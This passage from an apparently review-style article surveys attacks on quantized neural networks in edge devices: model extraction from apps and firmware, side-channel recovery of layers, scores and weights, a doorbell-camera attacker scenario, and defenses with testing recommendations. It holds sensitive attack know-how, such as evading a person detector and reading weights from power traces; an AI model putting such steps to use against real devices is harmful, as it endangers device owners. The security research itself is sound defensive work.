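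Apple ships most of these models in a compiled form that ordinary tools can't open. Agyemang and colleagues converted 155 of the 855 compiled models they tried into a form that loads and makes predictions, which let them look for inputs that fool the models. Inserting invisible zero-width spaces changed the output of a text-message filter for Indian English on 13 of 20 messages.

Apple also reuses model files across products. All 22 models stored in one older format on the iPad were byte-for-byte identical to those on the iPhone. An attacker who finds an adversarial example for one product may therefore be able to use it on another.

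### Microcontroller firmware

A microcontroller normally stores its program and its network in flash memory inside the chip. Engineers load and inspect this memory through a debug port, and anyone who has the finished product can try to connect to the same port. Read-out protection blocks this access. On many STM32 chips, the family that Huckelberry and colleagues attacked, the first level stops the debug port from reading the flash, and switching the protection off erases the flash. The second level permanently disables the port, which also keeps the manufacturer from examining a faulty unit.

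The protection works only if the manufacturer enables it, and even then it can fail. Researchers have read protected memory on some STM32 chips through a flaw in the debug port, and on others by briefly disturbing the power supply as the chip started. These attacks require physical access to the device and depend on the exact chip. But an attacker may have to succeed only once, because every unit of a product usually holds the same model. Unlike with apps, nobody seems to have surveyed how many microcontroller products leave the protection off.

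Read-out protection also covers only the memory inside the chip. A network too large for the internal flash has to be stored in a separate memory chip, which an attacker may be able to read directly. A manufacturer's downloadable update file can also contain the whole model. More than half of the Apple files came from system images rather than devices.

Once an attacker has the firmware, the remaining work depends on how the developer packaged the network. A separate TensorFlow Lite Micro model is easy to read because its format is documented. Translating the network into program code slows an attacker down, but perhaps not by much. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes REDLC, a tool for programs built with TVM, which compiles networks into machine code. REDLC recovered 18 common networks with 99% accuracy, and the attacks that followed cut the targets' accuracy by 89% on average.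 An unusual network might be harder to reconstruct.

### What the chip gives away as it runs

An attacker who cannot read the memory can measure the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions from outside. Both depend on the operations the chip performs and the numbers it handles, because a chip uses slightly more power when it changes more bits. Security researchers call a recording of these measurements during one run a trace.

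The structure of the computation is the easiest thing to read from a trace, because layers of different types and sizes produce different patterns. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovered each layer's settings, including its type, size, filters and activation function, from Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for 8-bit networks. Its accuracy was 99.91% on networks such as MobileNet V3 and ResNet-50.

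One attack works through the network one layer at a time, comparing the target's emissions with those of candidate layers. Earlier methods trained a classifier on traces from a fixed set of networks and failed on designs outside that set. Building the comparisons during the attack avoids this problem but takes more computing time.

The attack requires a laboratory and a device that the attacker can partly take apart. Kurian and colleagues removed the fan and heat sink, located the chip using a data sheet, and moved a probe across its surface to find the strongest signal. Their attacker must also be able to run other models on the device, but doesn't need to see the target model's outputs or have any of its training data.

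TPUXtract doesn't recover weights, so the attacker still has to train a surrogate. Knowing the architecture may not improve that surrogate much. Huckelberry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 surrogates with very different architectures, neither of which matched the target's, and the two surrogates agreed with the target about equally often.

Traces can also reveal the bit-width. In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) used a sensor circuit on the same FPGA as the network, so their attacker never has to touch the chip. They distinguished 4-bit from 6-bit networks, and identified how many operations ran in parallel, with more than 95% accuracy. Averaging four traces removed the remaining errors. But the attacker only had to choose among eight versions, and had 800 example traces of each. An ordinary microcontroller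 also has no spare circuitry to build such a sensor from.

A manufacturer can make traces less informative. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) trained several interchangeable sets of weights for each layer and had the Edge TPU pick among them at random on every run. A standard leakage test then found no clear signal in most of the network, and accuracy changed by less than 1%. Each extra set increases the model's size and running time. The defense protects the weights but probably wouldn't hide the layer settings, since every set of weights for a layer has the same shape.

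### Recovering the class scores

A device that displays only a label still computes a score for every class. *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* shows that an attacker can read these scores from the chip's emissions and use them to make adversarial examples. The target was an 8-bit classifier of handwritten digits that ran on an STM32F767 microcontroller using the open-source framework NNoM.

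The researchers measured the last step, softmax, in which the chip must load each raw score from memory to turn the scores into probabilities. They recorded 1.9 million traces with known scores and trained a small neural network to infer scores from traces. With it, they could recover all ten scores from five traces of the same picture. A simpler statistical method was right only about 66% of the time with 11 traces.

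They then passed the scores to ZOO. For comparison, they trained a substitute network of the same architecture on pictures the target had labeled and transferred examples from it.

| | Scores from emissions, then ZOO | Substitute network |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that fooled the target (%) | 100 | 56.6 |
| Average L2 size | 7.54 | 5.80 |
| Queries | 1.9 million | 6,000 |

The 100% success rate is less impressive than it looks, because ZOO works on the target itself and any example it completes fools the target by definition. Sometimes it didn't find one within 10,000 iterations, and each attempt of that length takes up to 50,000 traces. The perturbations were also large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 7.54 on a 28×28 picture means a typical change of about a quarter of the brightness range.

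Still, ZOO worked here, although it had no effect on Costa and Pinto's 8-bit CIFAR-10 network. A likely reason is that the emissions reveal the raw scores before the device turns them into rounded probabilities.

The preparation is resource-intensive, but the attacker can reuse it against other networks that run on the same chip and framework. It is most useful against a device whose outputs the attacker can't see. An attacker who can see the labels could try a label-only attack such as Boundary, which needs no probe. The researchers left a comparison of the two approaches for later work.

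### Recovering weights one neuron at a time

Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2026), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, tried to extract the weights. Their attacker knows the architecture and sees only output labels, but has no training images and no second device to practice on. The chip was again an STM32F767, but this time the networks used 32-bit floating point.

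The emissions show whether ReLU has set a neuron's output to zero. By varying the input, the attacker can find a point where the neuron switches between on and off, and there its sum must be zero:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b = 0

Suppose a neuron with two inputs switches at (1, 0) and at (0, 2). The first point gives w₁ = −b and the second gives w₂ = −b/2, so the first weight is twice the second. The attacker doesn't learn the overall size of the weights but doesn't need to, because the next layer can compensate for it. The attacker then compares neurons to determine the sign and moves on to the next layer.

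Copying a shortened MobileNet with 5,234 parameters took about 400,000 queries, and the copy gave the same label as the original on 88.4% of test pictures. Copying a plain network with 1.7 million parameters took 67 million queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 93.2%. PGD examples made on the copies fooled the originals more than 95% of the time.

Most of the disagreement comes from the last layer. It has no ReLU, so Coqueret and colleagues had to train it on the target's labels. When they gave the MobileNet copy the true last layer, agreement rose to 99.6%. Training a whole MobileNet on labels for the same random inputs gave only 21.1% agreement. The emissions therefore greatly help an attacker who has no suitable pictures.

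All these results assume that every reading of a neuron's state is correct. In the actual measurements, a single trace gave the right state 85.9% of the time. Finding a switching point takes about 40 readings, and the chance that all 40 are right is 0.859⁴⁰, or 0.2%. Taking 13 traces for each reading and using the majority result raises the accuracy to 99.9%, which makes about 96% of switching points correct.

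This also multiplies the work by 13, to roughly five million traces for the MobileNet and 870 million for the larger network. The fastest board in Huckelberry and colleagues' tests managed 30 runs a second. At that rate, the MobileNet would take two days and the larger network 11 months. At four bytes per weight, the larger network wouldn't fit in the chip's 2 MB of flash, so its result presumably comes from simulation.

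The method may also work less well on 8-bit networks, because it needs to locate switching points precisely. Going from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers raised the largest error in the MobileNet's first layer from 2⁻⁴⁶·⁶ to 2⁻¹⁸·⁹, and the errors grew from layer to layer. With 8-bit inputs, an attacker could locate a switching point only to the nearest whole step.

### Why weights are harder to recover than encryption keys

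The more common approach, correlation power analysis, comes from attacks on encryption. The attacker guesses a secret number, predicts how the chip's power use would vary between inputs if the guess were right, and checks the prediction against the traces.

For example, suppose a device uses more power when the product of an input and a secret weight has more ones in binary. If the weight is 5, inputs of 1 and 3 give 5 and 15, or 101 and 1111 in binary, so the number of ones rises from two to four. If the weight is 3, the products are 3 and 9, or 11 and 1001, which both have two ones. Higher power use for the second input therefore suggests that the weight is 5 rather than 3. Real attacks compare thousands of guesses over thousands of power traces.

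Qaiss and colleagues asked whether this method can recover a complete, trained network. They simulated traces without noise, which gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage. The table shows how many traces the attacker needed to make a copy that matched the original's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and, for comparison, how many it takes to recover an encryption key.

| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces |
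|---|---|---|---|
| AES encryption key | 1 | 16 bytes | fewer than 10 |
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | more than 200,000 |

A network's depth matters much more than its size. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have about the same number of weights, but even 200,000 traces weren't enough to extract ResNet-18, and analyzing them cost more than $5,000 in computing time.

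One reason is that a classifier discards information as it processes a picture. Pictures that differ in thousands of pixels produce increasingly similar values in the deeper layers, but the attacker needs varied values to tell one guess from another. Encryption keeps values varied because it scrambles its data thoroughly. The attacker also needs pictures like those the network was trained on, which worked much better than random inputs.

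Floating-point rounding is the other reason some weights can't be recovered exactly. The networks used 16-bit floats, which are spaced about 0.008 apart between 8 and 16. If a neuron's running sum is 8 and the next product is 0.002 or 0.003, the result is 8 in both cases, so two different weights leave identical traces. Even 150,000 noise-free traces were not enough to recover every weight of the eight-layer network exactly.

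Noise increases the number of traces an attacker needs. With a small amount of noise, the eight-layer network needed about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. Doubling the noise raised this to 400,000, and after another doubling, 800,000 were too few.

To find a realistic level, Qaiss and colleagues matched their simulation to *BarraCUDA* (2023), which measured weights leaking from Nvidia graphics chips for edge devices. At that level, more than 50 times the highest in the tests just described, they used 12.24 million traces to recover 33.9% of the first-layer weights and 1.7% of the second-layer weights of a trained EfficientNet-B0.

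The earlier experiment had looked more successful because it used random weights and gave the attacker the correct values of all previous weights at each step. In a real attack, mistakes in recovering earlier weights carry over to later steps.

A graphics chip is an especially noisy target because it runs many operations at once. A simple microcontroller runs few, so an attacker could need far fewer traces, though the simulation doesn't establish this.

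### What changes with integers

Qaiss and colleagues think integer networks may be easier to attack, but they didn't test any. The arithmetic partly supports this. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, compared with about 35,000 16-bit floats in the range they searched. Integer products also add up exactly in a 32-bit sum, so different weights always give different sums unless the input is zero. But deep layers would still have little variety, and rounding activations to 8 bits could reduce it further.

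In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) tested correlation power analysis on integer weights in an FPGA. When the circuit did one multiplication at a time, about 20,000 power traces were enough to recover two 8-bit weights together, out of 65,536 possible pairs. With eight or more multiplications in parallel, they couldn't recover any weights from 100,000 traces.

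In their circuit, the parallel units all process the same input with different weights, and the measured power is the sum of what they all draw. A probe small enough to pick up only a few units might separate them, but Brosch and colleagues didn't try this. Their results suggest that an ordinary microcontroller, which does only a few multiplications at a time, leaks its weights more readily than an accelerator that does thousands. However, they recovered individual weights, mostly random ones, not a complete network. It is still unknown whether integer networks also become exponentially harder to copy as they get deeper.

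### Why an approximate copy may be enough

An attacker can fool a network without having its exact weights. Qaiss and colleagues ran PGD with a budget of 5/255 on their imperfect copies of the eight-layer network. Examples made on a copy built from 5,000 noise-free traces fooled the original about as often as examples made on the original itself, and more often than examples made on a surrogate trained on CIFAR-10.

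Small errors in the weights often don't change the network's output. If a wrong weight changes a neuron's sum from −0.30 to −0.28, ReLU outputs zero either way. A weight whose input is always zero has no effect at all. In one late layer of VGG-11, the attack missed many weights because their inputs were always zero, so these errors didn't affect the copy's answers.

Quantization also shows that a transfer attack can work despite small errors in the copied model. An 8-bit network is an approximate copy of the full-precision original, yet PGD examples transferred almost perfectly between the two versions of EEGNet. Errors in a stolen copy would hinder DeepFool much more than PGD.

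If extraction fails at some layer, the attacker can still use the layers before it and train the rest on labeled pictures. In Qaiss and colleagues' tests, adversarial examples transferred better the more layers the attacker had recovered, but those layers came from noise-free traces. At the noise level of a real edge GPU, two-thirds of the first layer was wrong after 12 million traces. By contrast, Huckelberry and colleagues trained a working surrogate with only a few hours of queries and no probe.

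## Which attacker should a robustness claim assume?

A robustness claim should assume an attacker who knows the model, how the device runs it and any defense, because a manufacturer can't count on keeping these secret after selling the product. The claim can still limit the attacker's access, for instance to standing in front of the camera without being able to write pixel values directly. Surveys suggest that few outsiders have full access to a model today and that real attackers often have easier options. That may justify spending little to defend a particular product, but accuracy against a weak attacker still isn't evidence of robustness.

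### What practitioners report

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They asked each participant what outsiders could access in one AI project. The table shows the percentage of participants who gave each listed answer. The rest gave another answer or none.

| Part of the project | Open to outsiders | Closed to outsiders |
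|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 7.7 | 75.5 |
| Inputs to the running model | 39.5 | 48.1 |
| The model's outputs | 49.1 | 37.0 |
| Training data | 6.6 | 71.6 |

An attacker needs access to both the model and its inputs to compute gradients and then submit the altered input. Only 4.1% of participants reported this combination. The share was 34.6% for attackers who don't need access to the model.

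Just over half of participants either allowed no queries (about 37%) or set no limit (16%). Another 16% allowed fewer than 100. Eight of the 11 published black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of participants reported. At most a quarter of the projects would have allowed the 50,000 queries that Huckelberry and colleagues used to train their surrogate.

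An earlier survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), had similar results. It found that attackers use altered inputs and poisoned training data in practice, but that practitioners seemed to worry more about ordinary security problems such as access control and botnets. Participants who dismissed an attack often said their application or deployment made it infeasible. The paper also cites interviews with 15 practitioners that found evidence of attacks on AI systems, but only rudimentary ones.

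Some researchers who work on small devices draw the same conclusion. In *Quantitative Analysis of Deeply Quantized Tiny Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Zakariyya, Ayaz and colleagues consider white-box attacks less interesting than black-box ones because most companies don't publish the structure of the networks in their products.

These are reasonable arguments about how often attacks happen, but the surveys measured the access companies grant, and an attacker can sometimes take much more. A company that ships its model inside a phone app might answer that outsiders can't access it. Yet Zhou and colleagues extracted models from more than a third of the Android apps in which they found TensorFlow Lite. The 2023 survey also covered AI projects of every kind, including online services whose owners can count and block queries, whereas someone who owns a device can query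 it as often as its processor allows. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the real attack surface may be larger than their figures show.

In the same study, 48.1% of participants said they fine-tune models from third parties. If the starting model is public, an attacker can download it and have a network closely related to the product's, without access to the product.

### Why secrecy is a poor foundation

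In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy learns its design. Only the key has to stay secret, and its users can easily change it. Cryptographers still follow this principle because designs leak and because outside experts can look for flaws in a public design before an enemy does.

A neural network's weights are the part most worth hiding, but they don't work like a cryptographic key. Every unit of the product usually holds the same weights, and replacing them means training a new network and updating every device. Huckelberry and colleagues point out that such updates are difficult or impossible for many embedded systems. A leaked model may therefore help attackers for as long as people use the product.

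The manufacturer also gives the secret to anybody who buys the device. Extracting the model may take a few minutes or months of laboratory work, but a robustness claim that depends on extraction being difficult becomes false as soon as one person does it and publishes the result.

Testing against a well-informed attacker should also cover less informed ones, because an attacker can always ignore what they know. If A(K) is the network's accuracy against the best possible attack that uses knowledge K, then

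A(K and more) ≤ A(K)

This rule can fail in real tests because researchers never run the best possible attack. For example, Square L∞ did far less damage when run directly on Costa and Pinto's 8-bit CIFAR-10 network than when its examples were transferred from the full-precision parent. Even when a claim assumes a strong attacker, testing it therefore requires several attacks, including ones that use little information.

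### Four attackers and one doorbell

Suppose a doorbell camera runs an 8-bit person detector on a microcontroller and alerts the owner when it detects somebody. The attacker wants to stand at the door without setting off an alert.

| Attacker | Likely knowledge | Way to reach the installed unit's model | Easier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | The brand, perhaps the product name | Through the lens, often with one try | Stay out of view or cover the lens |
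| Buyer of an identical unit | The answer to any input, perhaps the whole model file | Through the lens, after practicing with injected pictures on their own unit | Cover the lens, or find a software flaw that works remotely |
| Someone with brief access to the installed unit | Little, unless they have studied another unit | Injected pictures | Cut the power or replay pictures of an empty porch |
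| Insider | Weights, full-precision parent, training data, defenses | Through the lens | Alter the model or switch off alerts |

The passer-by could wear a pattern designed to fool a public person detector and hope that it also fools this one. The pattern would have to work at different distances and angles and in different light, and it could change only the part of the picture that the wearer covers. The benchmark person detector uses images of 96×96 pixels. If the camera's view is three meters wide at the passer-by's distance, each pixel covers about three centimeters, so finer details disappear. A faint change of eight brightness levels would probably also be lost in shadows and sensor noise. The passer-by therefore needs a bold pattern, and we can infer very little about robustness to one from accuracy at a budget of 8/255. But this attacker could also put tape over the lens, so an adversarial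 pattern is mostly worth the trouble if the attack has to look innocent.

An attacker who buys the device can experiment in private, injecting pictures as Huckelberry and colleagues did. They suggest that an attacker without an output pin to read might infer the model's output from the chip's power use or the timing of its Wi-Fi packets. Making enough queries to train a surrogate model takes a few hours at most.

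The surrogate built from those queries helps the buyer design a pattern, but the pattern still has to work on the camera in somebody else's doorbell. The buyer can prepare by mounting the purchased unit next to their own front door and testing printed patterns in the morning, at noon and at night. While studying the unit, they might instead find an ordinary security flaw that switches off alerts over the network, which would be far more useful to them than a pattern on a coat.

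Someone with brief access to the installed unit can inject images into it, so this is the only one of the four attackers whose final attack resembles the usual digital experiments. Ten minutes would allow about 3,800 queries on the slowest of Huckelberry and colleagues' boards and at most 18,000 on the fastest, so this attacker would do better to prepare on another unit. Replaying footage of an empty porch is simpler and more reliable than a small perturbation, unless someone, such as a guard, is watching the same feed. If someone is watching, the attacker would have to alter each frame as it arrives or use one universal perturbation for all of them.

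The insider knows the most but may have no better access to the installed unit than the passer-by. With full knowledge of the model, AutoAttack almost always succeeded in digital tests against Costa and Pinto's 8-bit person detector. But an insider who still works for the company has simpler options, such as planting a backdoor or disabling alerts on the company's server. The bigger danger for a robustness claim is an insider who leaves with the files and publishes them, because every passer-by could then use them.

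The sensible worst case for this doorbell is an attacker with the insider's knowledge and the passer-by's access. Digital tests are still useful for comparing networks because they are easy to run and repeat, but they overstate the attacker's control over the picture and understate how large a change the attacker can make. Neither Costa and Pinto nor Huckelberry and colleagues tested attacks through a lens, so their results don't show how an 8-bit person detector would respond to a printed pattern.

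### One unit can stand in for all of them

Two doorbells with the same model file, preprocessing and runtime compute the same function. An altered picture that fools one also fools the other, at least on ordinary digital chips. An attacker can therefore do all the slow work on a single unit.

Reusing an attack across many devices can make it worthwhile. Grosse and colleagues note that attackers weigh costs against benefits. A month of work to defeat one doorbell would rarely be worth the effort, but if the same pattern works on 10,000 doorbells, a month of 160 working hours comes to about one minute per doorbell. The attacker could also sell the pattern to people who know nothing about neural networks.

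An attack is less certain to work on other devices when it has to pass through the camera. Doorbells hang at different heights and face different backgrounds, so the same coat produces different pixels on each. Some units may also run older firmware with a different model. Huckelberry and colleagues argue that one physical pattern could work across millions of devices, which is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it.

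A manufacturer could try to prevent reuse of an attack by installing differently trained networks on different units. This would probably stop only delicate attacks, since PGD examples transferred well between Ravikumar and colleagues' separately trained networks. The manufacturer would also have to test and maintain every version.

### Secrecy as a defense

Bernhard and colleagues' ensemble of five networks is a good test of secrecy because it assumes an attacker who knows the model but not its implementation. The ensemble outputs a prediction only if at least four networks agree on CIFAR-10, or all five on SVHN.

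Bernhard and colleagues count an attack as harmless if the ensemble gives the correct answer or no answer. The percentages in the table are for adversarial examples made on the full-precision network with the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked pictures that did no harm | 60 | 84 |
| Attacked pictures that got an answer | 54 | 15 |
| Clean pictures that got an answer | 87 | 87 |
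| Accuracy on those clean pictures | 90 | 98 |

Most of this protection comes from the ensemble declining to answer. On CIFAR-10, it answered on 54% of the attacked images and was wrong on 40% of all attacked images, so about three-quarters of its answers were wrong. On SVHN, it rarely answered, and almost all the answers it gave were wrong.

Whether withholding an answer is harmless depends on the product. If the doorbell sends no alert when its networks disagree, a withheld answer is what the attacker wants. If it sends an alert every time they disagree, the owner gets false alarms. A detector that checks one frame a second and withholds an answer on 13% of them would raise about 470 alerts an hour, though the errors would come in clusters.

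The ensemble also correctly classifies fewer clean CIFAR-10 images, 78% (0.87 × 0.90) compared with 89% for the full-precision network alone.

Other attacks did better against the ensemble. Only 44% of BIM examples and 41% of SPSA examples from the full-precision CIFAR-10 network were harmless. The fully binary network alone kept 64% accuracy on transferred BIM examples, which is better than the ensemble that included it.

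Even a little knowledge of the implementation helps the attacker. When Bernhard and colleagues made Carlini-Wagner examples on the ensemble's 3-bit member instead of the full-precision network, the harmless share on CIFAR-10 fell from 60% to 42%. An attacker with all five networks could go further by picking a wrong label t and minimizing the total loss

J₁(x + δ, t) + J₂(x + δ, t) + … + J₅(x + δ, t)

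where each J is one network's loss for label t. A perturbation δ that makes this sum small pushes all five networks toward the same wrong answer, so their agreement no longer protects anything. Bernhard and colleagues didn't test such an attack, but they concede that the defense is useless against an attacker who knows the implementation details. They suggest using it alongside other defenses. That seems fair for raising an attacker's costs, but the 60% and 84% shouldn't appear in a robustness claim without the assumption behind them.

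### Defenses that work in the open

An attacker gains little from knowing that a network was adversarially trained, because the network has already trained on attacks that use full knowledge of it. Adversarial training also adds nothing to the finished network's running time or memory use, which matters on a microcontroller.

Costa and Pinto trained full-precision networks with several defenses and then quantized them. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the 8-bit networks for three kinds of training. The adversarial examples used against each network were made on its own full-precision parent. The last column gives the average L2 size of the changes made by the Carlini-Wagner attack.

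| Task and training | No attack | AutoAttack | Carlini-Wagner L∞ | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 87.5 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, distillation | 82.6 | 65.7 | 5.0 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training with PGD | 81.8 | 73.2 | 18.0 | 0.66 |
| Person detection, ordinary | 91.0 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 0.81 |
| Person detection, distillation | 82.9 | 69.7 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| Person detection, adversarial training with PGD | 78.5 | 81.4 | 42.6 | 1.76 |

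AutoAttack alone would make distillation look like a strong defense. But the Carlini-Wagner attack broke it with changes no larger than it needed on the ordinary network, so distillation probably made AutoAttack's search harder without moving the decision boundary much. DeepFool's results support this, since the average change it needed on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.08 to 0.09.

Adversarial training worked more convincingly, because the Carlini-Wagner attack needed changes more than twice as large and still did less damage. Costa and Pinto conclude that none of the training defenses stops adversarial examples from transferring to quantized networks. That is true if the attacker can make changes of any size, but the larger changes suggest that adversarial training would help against an attacker with a fixed limit.

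The AutoAttack budget was only about an eighth of the usual 8/255, so we can infer little from the 73.2% figure about larger perturbations. The person detector's accuracy was higher under attack than without one, presumably because the two figures come from different sets of pictures. It is safest to read that result as no visible loss of accuracy.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The coffee-plant network lost only one percentage point, but the person detector's error rate rose from 9.0% to 21.5%. A doorbell maker might reasonably decide against more than doubling everyday errors to prevent an attack when an attacker could just put tape over the lens. The maker should then say that the detector isn't robust to adversarial examples, instead of reporting its accuracy against an attacker too weak to reveal the problem.

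The method of adversarial training also matters. A variant that trains on examples made with other networks left the 8-bit person detector with 2.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as with ordinary training, and lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. Costa and Pinto found that whenever a defense protected a full-precision network, it also protected the quantized versions, but the reverse wasn't true. Defensive distillation seemed to protect some 8-bit networks from Square L2 but not the full-precision versions, which fits the earlier evidence that rounding hampers this attack.

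They also tested two defenses that clean up the input before it reaches the network. Feature Squeezing reduces the number of colors and smooths the picture, and Pixel Defend uses a second, generative network to remove the perturbation. Both worked well against small perturbations. But Costa and Pinto reused examples made for the undefended networks, so these tests assume an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. Pixel Defend also needed too many computing resources for them to test it on anything larger than CIFAR-10's 32×32 pictures, which makes it an unlikely choice for a microcontroller.

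Zakariyya and colleagues built a 410 KB network with ternary weights and credit its robustness to Jacobian regularization. This technique adds a penalty to the training loss L:

L + λ‖J(x)‖²

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A small perturbation δ moves the output vector by at most about ‖J(x)‖ · ‖δ‖, so a smaller ‖J(x)‖ makes the network less sensitive. For example, if ‖J(x)‖ is 2 and δ has an L2 size of 0.1, the output vector moves by at most about 0.2.

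They argue that their quantization-aware training applies this penalty automatically because it computes each layer's derivatives during backpropagation. That argument is weak, because ordinary training computes the same derivatives and computing them doesn't make them smaller.

Their network did better than the MLPerf Tiny benchmark network against most attacks on a speech task and against three of six attacks on SVHN, but the benchmark's ResNet was generally more robust on CIFAR-10. In the main comparison, they ran Square Attack for at most ten iterations, whereas Costa and Pinto's settings allowed at least 1,000, so high accuracy against that attack is weak evidence of robustness.

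Another approach is to make the model harder to copy. Khaled, Gohring de Magalhães and Nicolescu (2025), in *DivQAT*, change quantization-aware training so that the quantized network keeps its labels but gives different probabilities from the original. They minimize

L − α · KL(quantized ‖ original)

where L is the usual loss, KL measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, and α sets the balance. Suppose the original gives a picture of a cat 90% for "cat" and 10% for "dog", while the quantized network gives 70% and 30%. The label is the same and KL is 0.15, but an attacker who trains a copy on these probabilities learns from misleading data.

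The table gives error rates, in percent, for the device's model and for a copy that an attacker trained with 50,000 queries. The defender wants a low error for the device's model and a high one for the copy.

| Dataset | Device's model, ordinary | Device's model, DivQAT | Copy, ordinary | Copy, DivQAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 36.3 | 42.4 | 58.5 | 65.3 |
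| Traffic signs | 7.2 | 6.9 | 50.2 | 52.0 |
| SVHN | 5.8 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 21.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the defense hurt the device's own model more than the copy. It worked better on SVHN, and much better against attacks that generate their own query images. One of those attacks produced a copy with a 90% error on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. But those attacks used 20 million queries, which would take more than a week at 30 images a second.

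Khaled and colleagues acknowledge that DivQAT may not help if the device reveals only labels, which are all that Huckelberry and colleagues' attacker sees. The defense does nothing against someone who extracts the model file. Khaled and colleagues measured how well the copy does the task and how often it disagrees with the device, but not whether adversarial examples made on the copy transfer to the device. A copy with a few points more error could be nearly as useful for an attack. Pushing the quantized network away from its original might also create more of the disagreements between the two that Hao and colleagues' DIVA attack exploits.

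### What to report and test

Words such as "white-box" leave too much open, so a robustness claim should say whether the attacker has each of these:

- the architecture and the full-precision weights
- the integer weights, scales and zero-points
- the quantization method, runtime and chip
- the preprocessing and any defense
- the training data or similar data
- labels or scores from the device, and how many queries

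Anyone making a robustness claim should also state the attacker's goal, the perturbation budget and its distance measure, and whether the input arrives digitally or through a camera. If the system can withhold an answer, they must state whether withholding one counts as a success for the attacker.

Developers should test whether adversarial examples transfer in both directions between the full-precision and quantized models. Examples from the full-precision model show what an attacker with the parent model can do to the device, and examples from the quantized model show whether someone who takes apart a cheap product can attack a larger system built on the same parent. One result doesn't predict the other. Comparing both with direct attacks also helps detect gradient masking. If transferred examples do more damage than direct ones at the same budget, the direct attack is failing and the accuracy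 measured under it is too high.

Any defense needs to be tested with an attack designed against it. An attack on an ensemble should target all members together. If a defense cleans the input, the attack should include the cleaning step when computing the perturbation, with a smooth approximation for any part that has no useful gradient. An attack on the 8-bit network itself should keep the rounding in the forward computation and use a straight-through gradient.

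The attacks should then count together. A picture is robust only if none of them succeeds on it, so the figure to report is

A = (pictures that survive every attack) / (all pictures tested)

If a network keeps 50% accuracy under one attack and 40% under another, A could be anywhere from zero to 40%, depending on how many pictures the network classifies correctly under both. Measured accuracy is also less certain when fewer pictures are tested. Costa and Pinto's accuracies for direct attacks on defended networks are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests that they used 200 pictures. With that many, an accuracy of 80% is uncertain by almost three percentage points.

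The final examples should run on the production device with its released firmware, since a simulation may use a different rounding rule or skip the preprocessing. For the doorbell, this means printing the best patterns and having people wear them in front of the camera. A useful claim would name the firmware version, assume the attacker has every file the company has, and report how often the installed unit detected people wearing patterns designed against that exact model, with the distances and lighting stated. The same page should give the detection rate for people in ordinary clothes, so that a buyer can see how much accuracy is lost to the defense.
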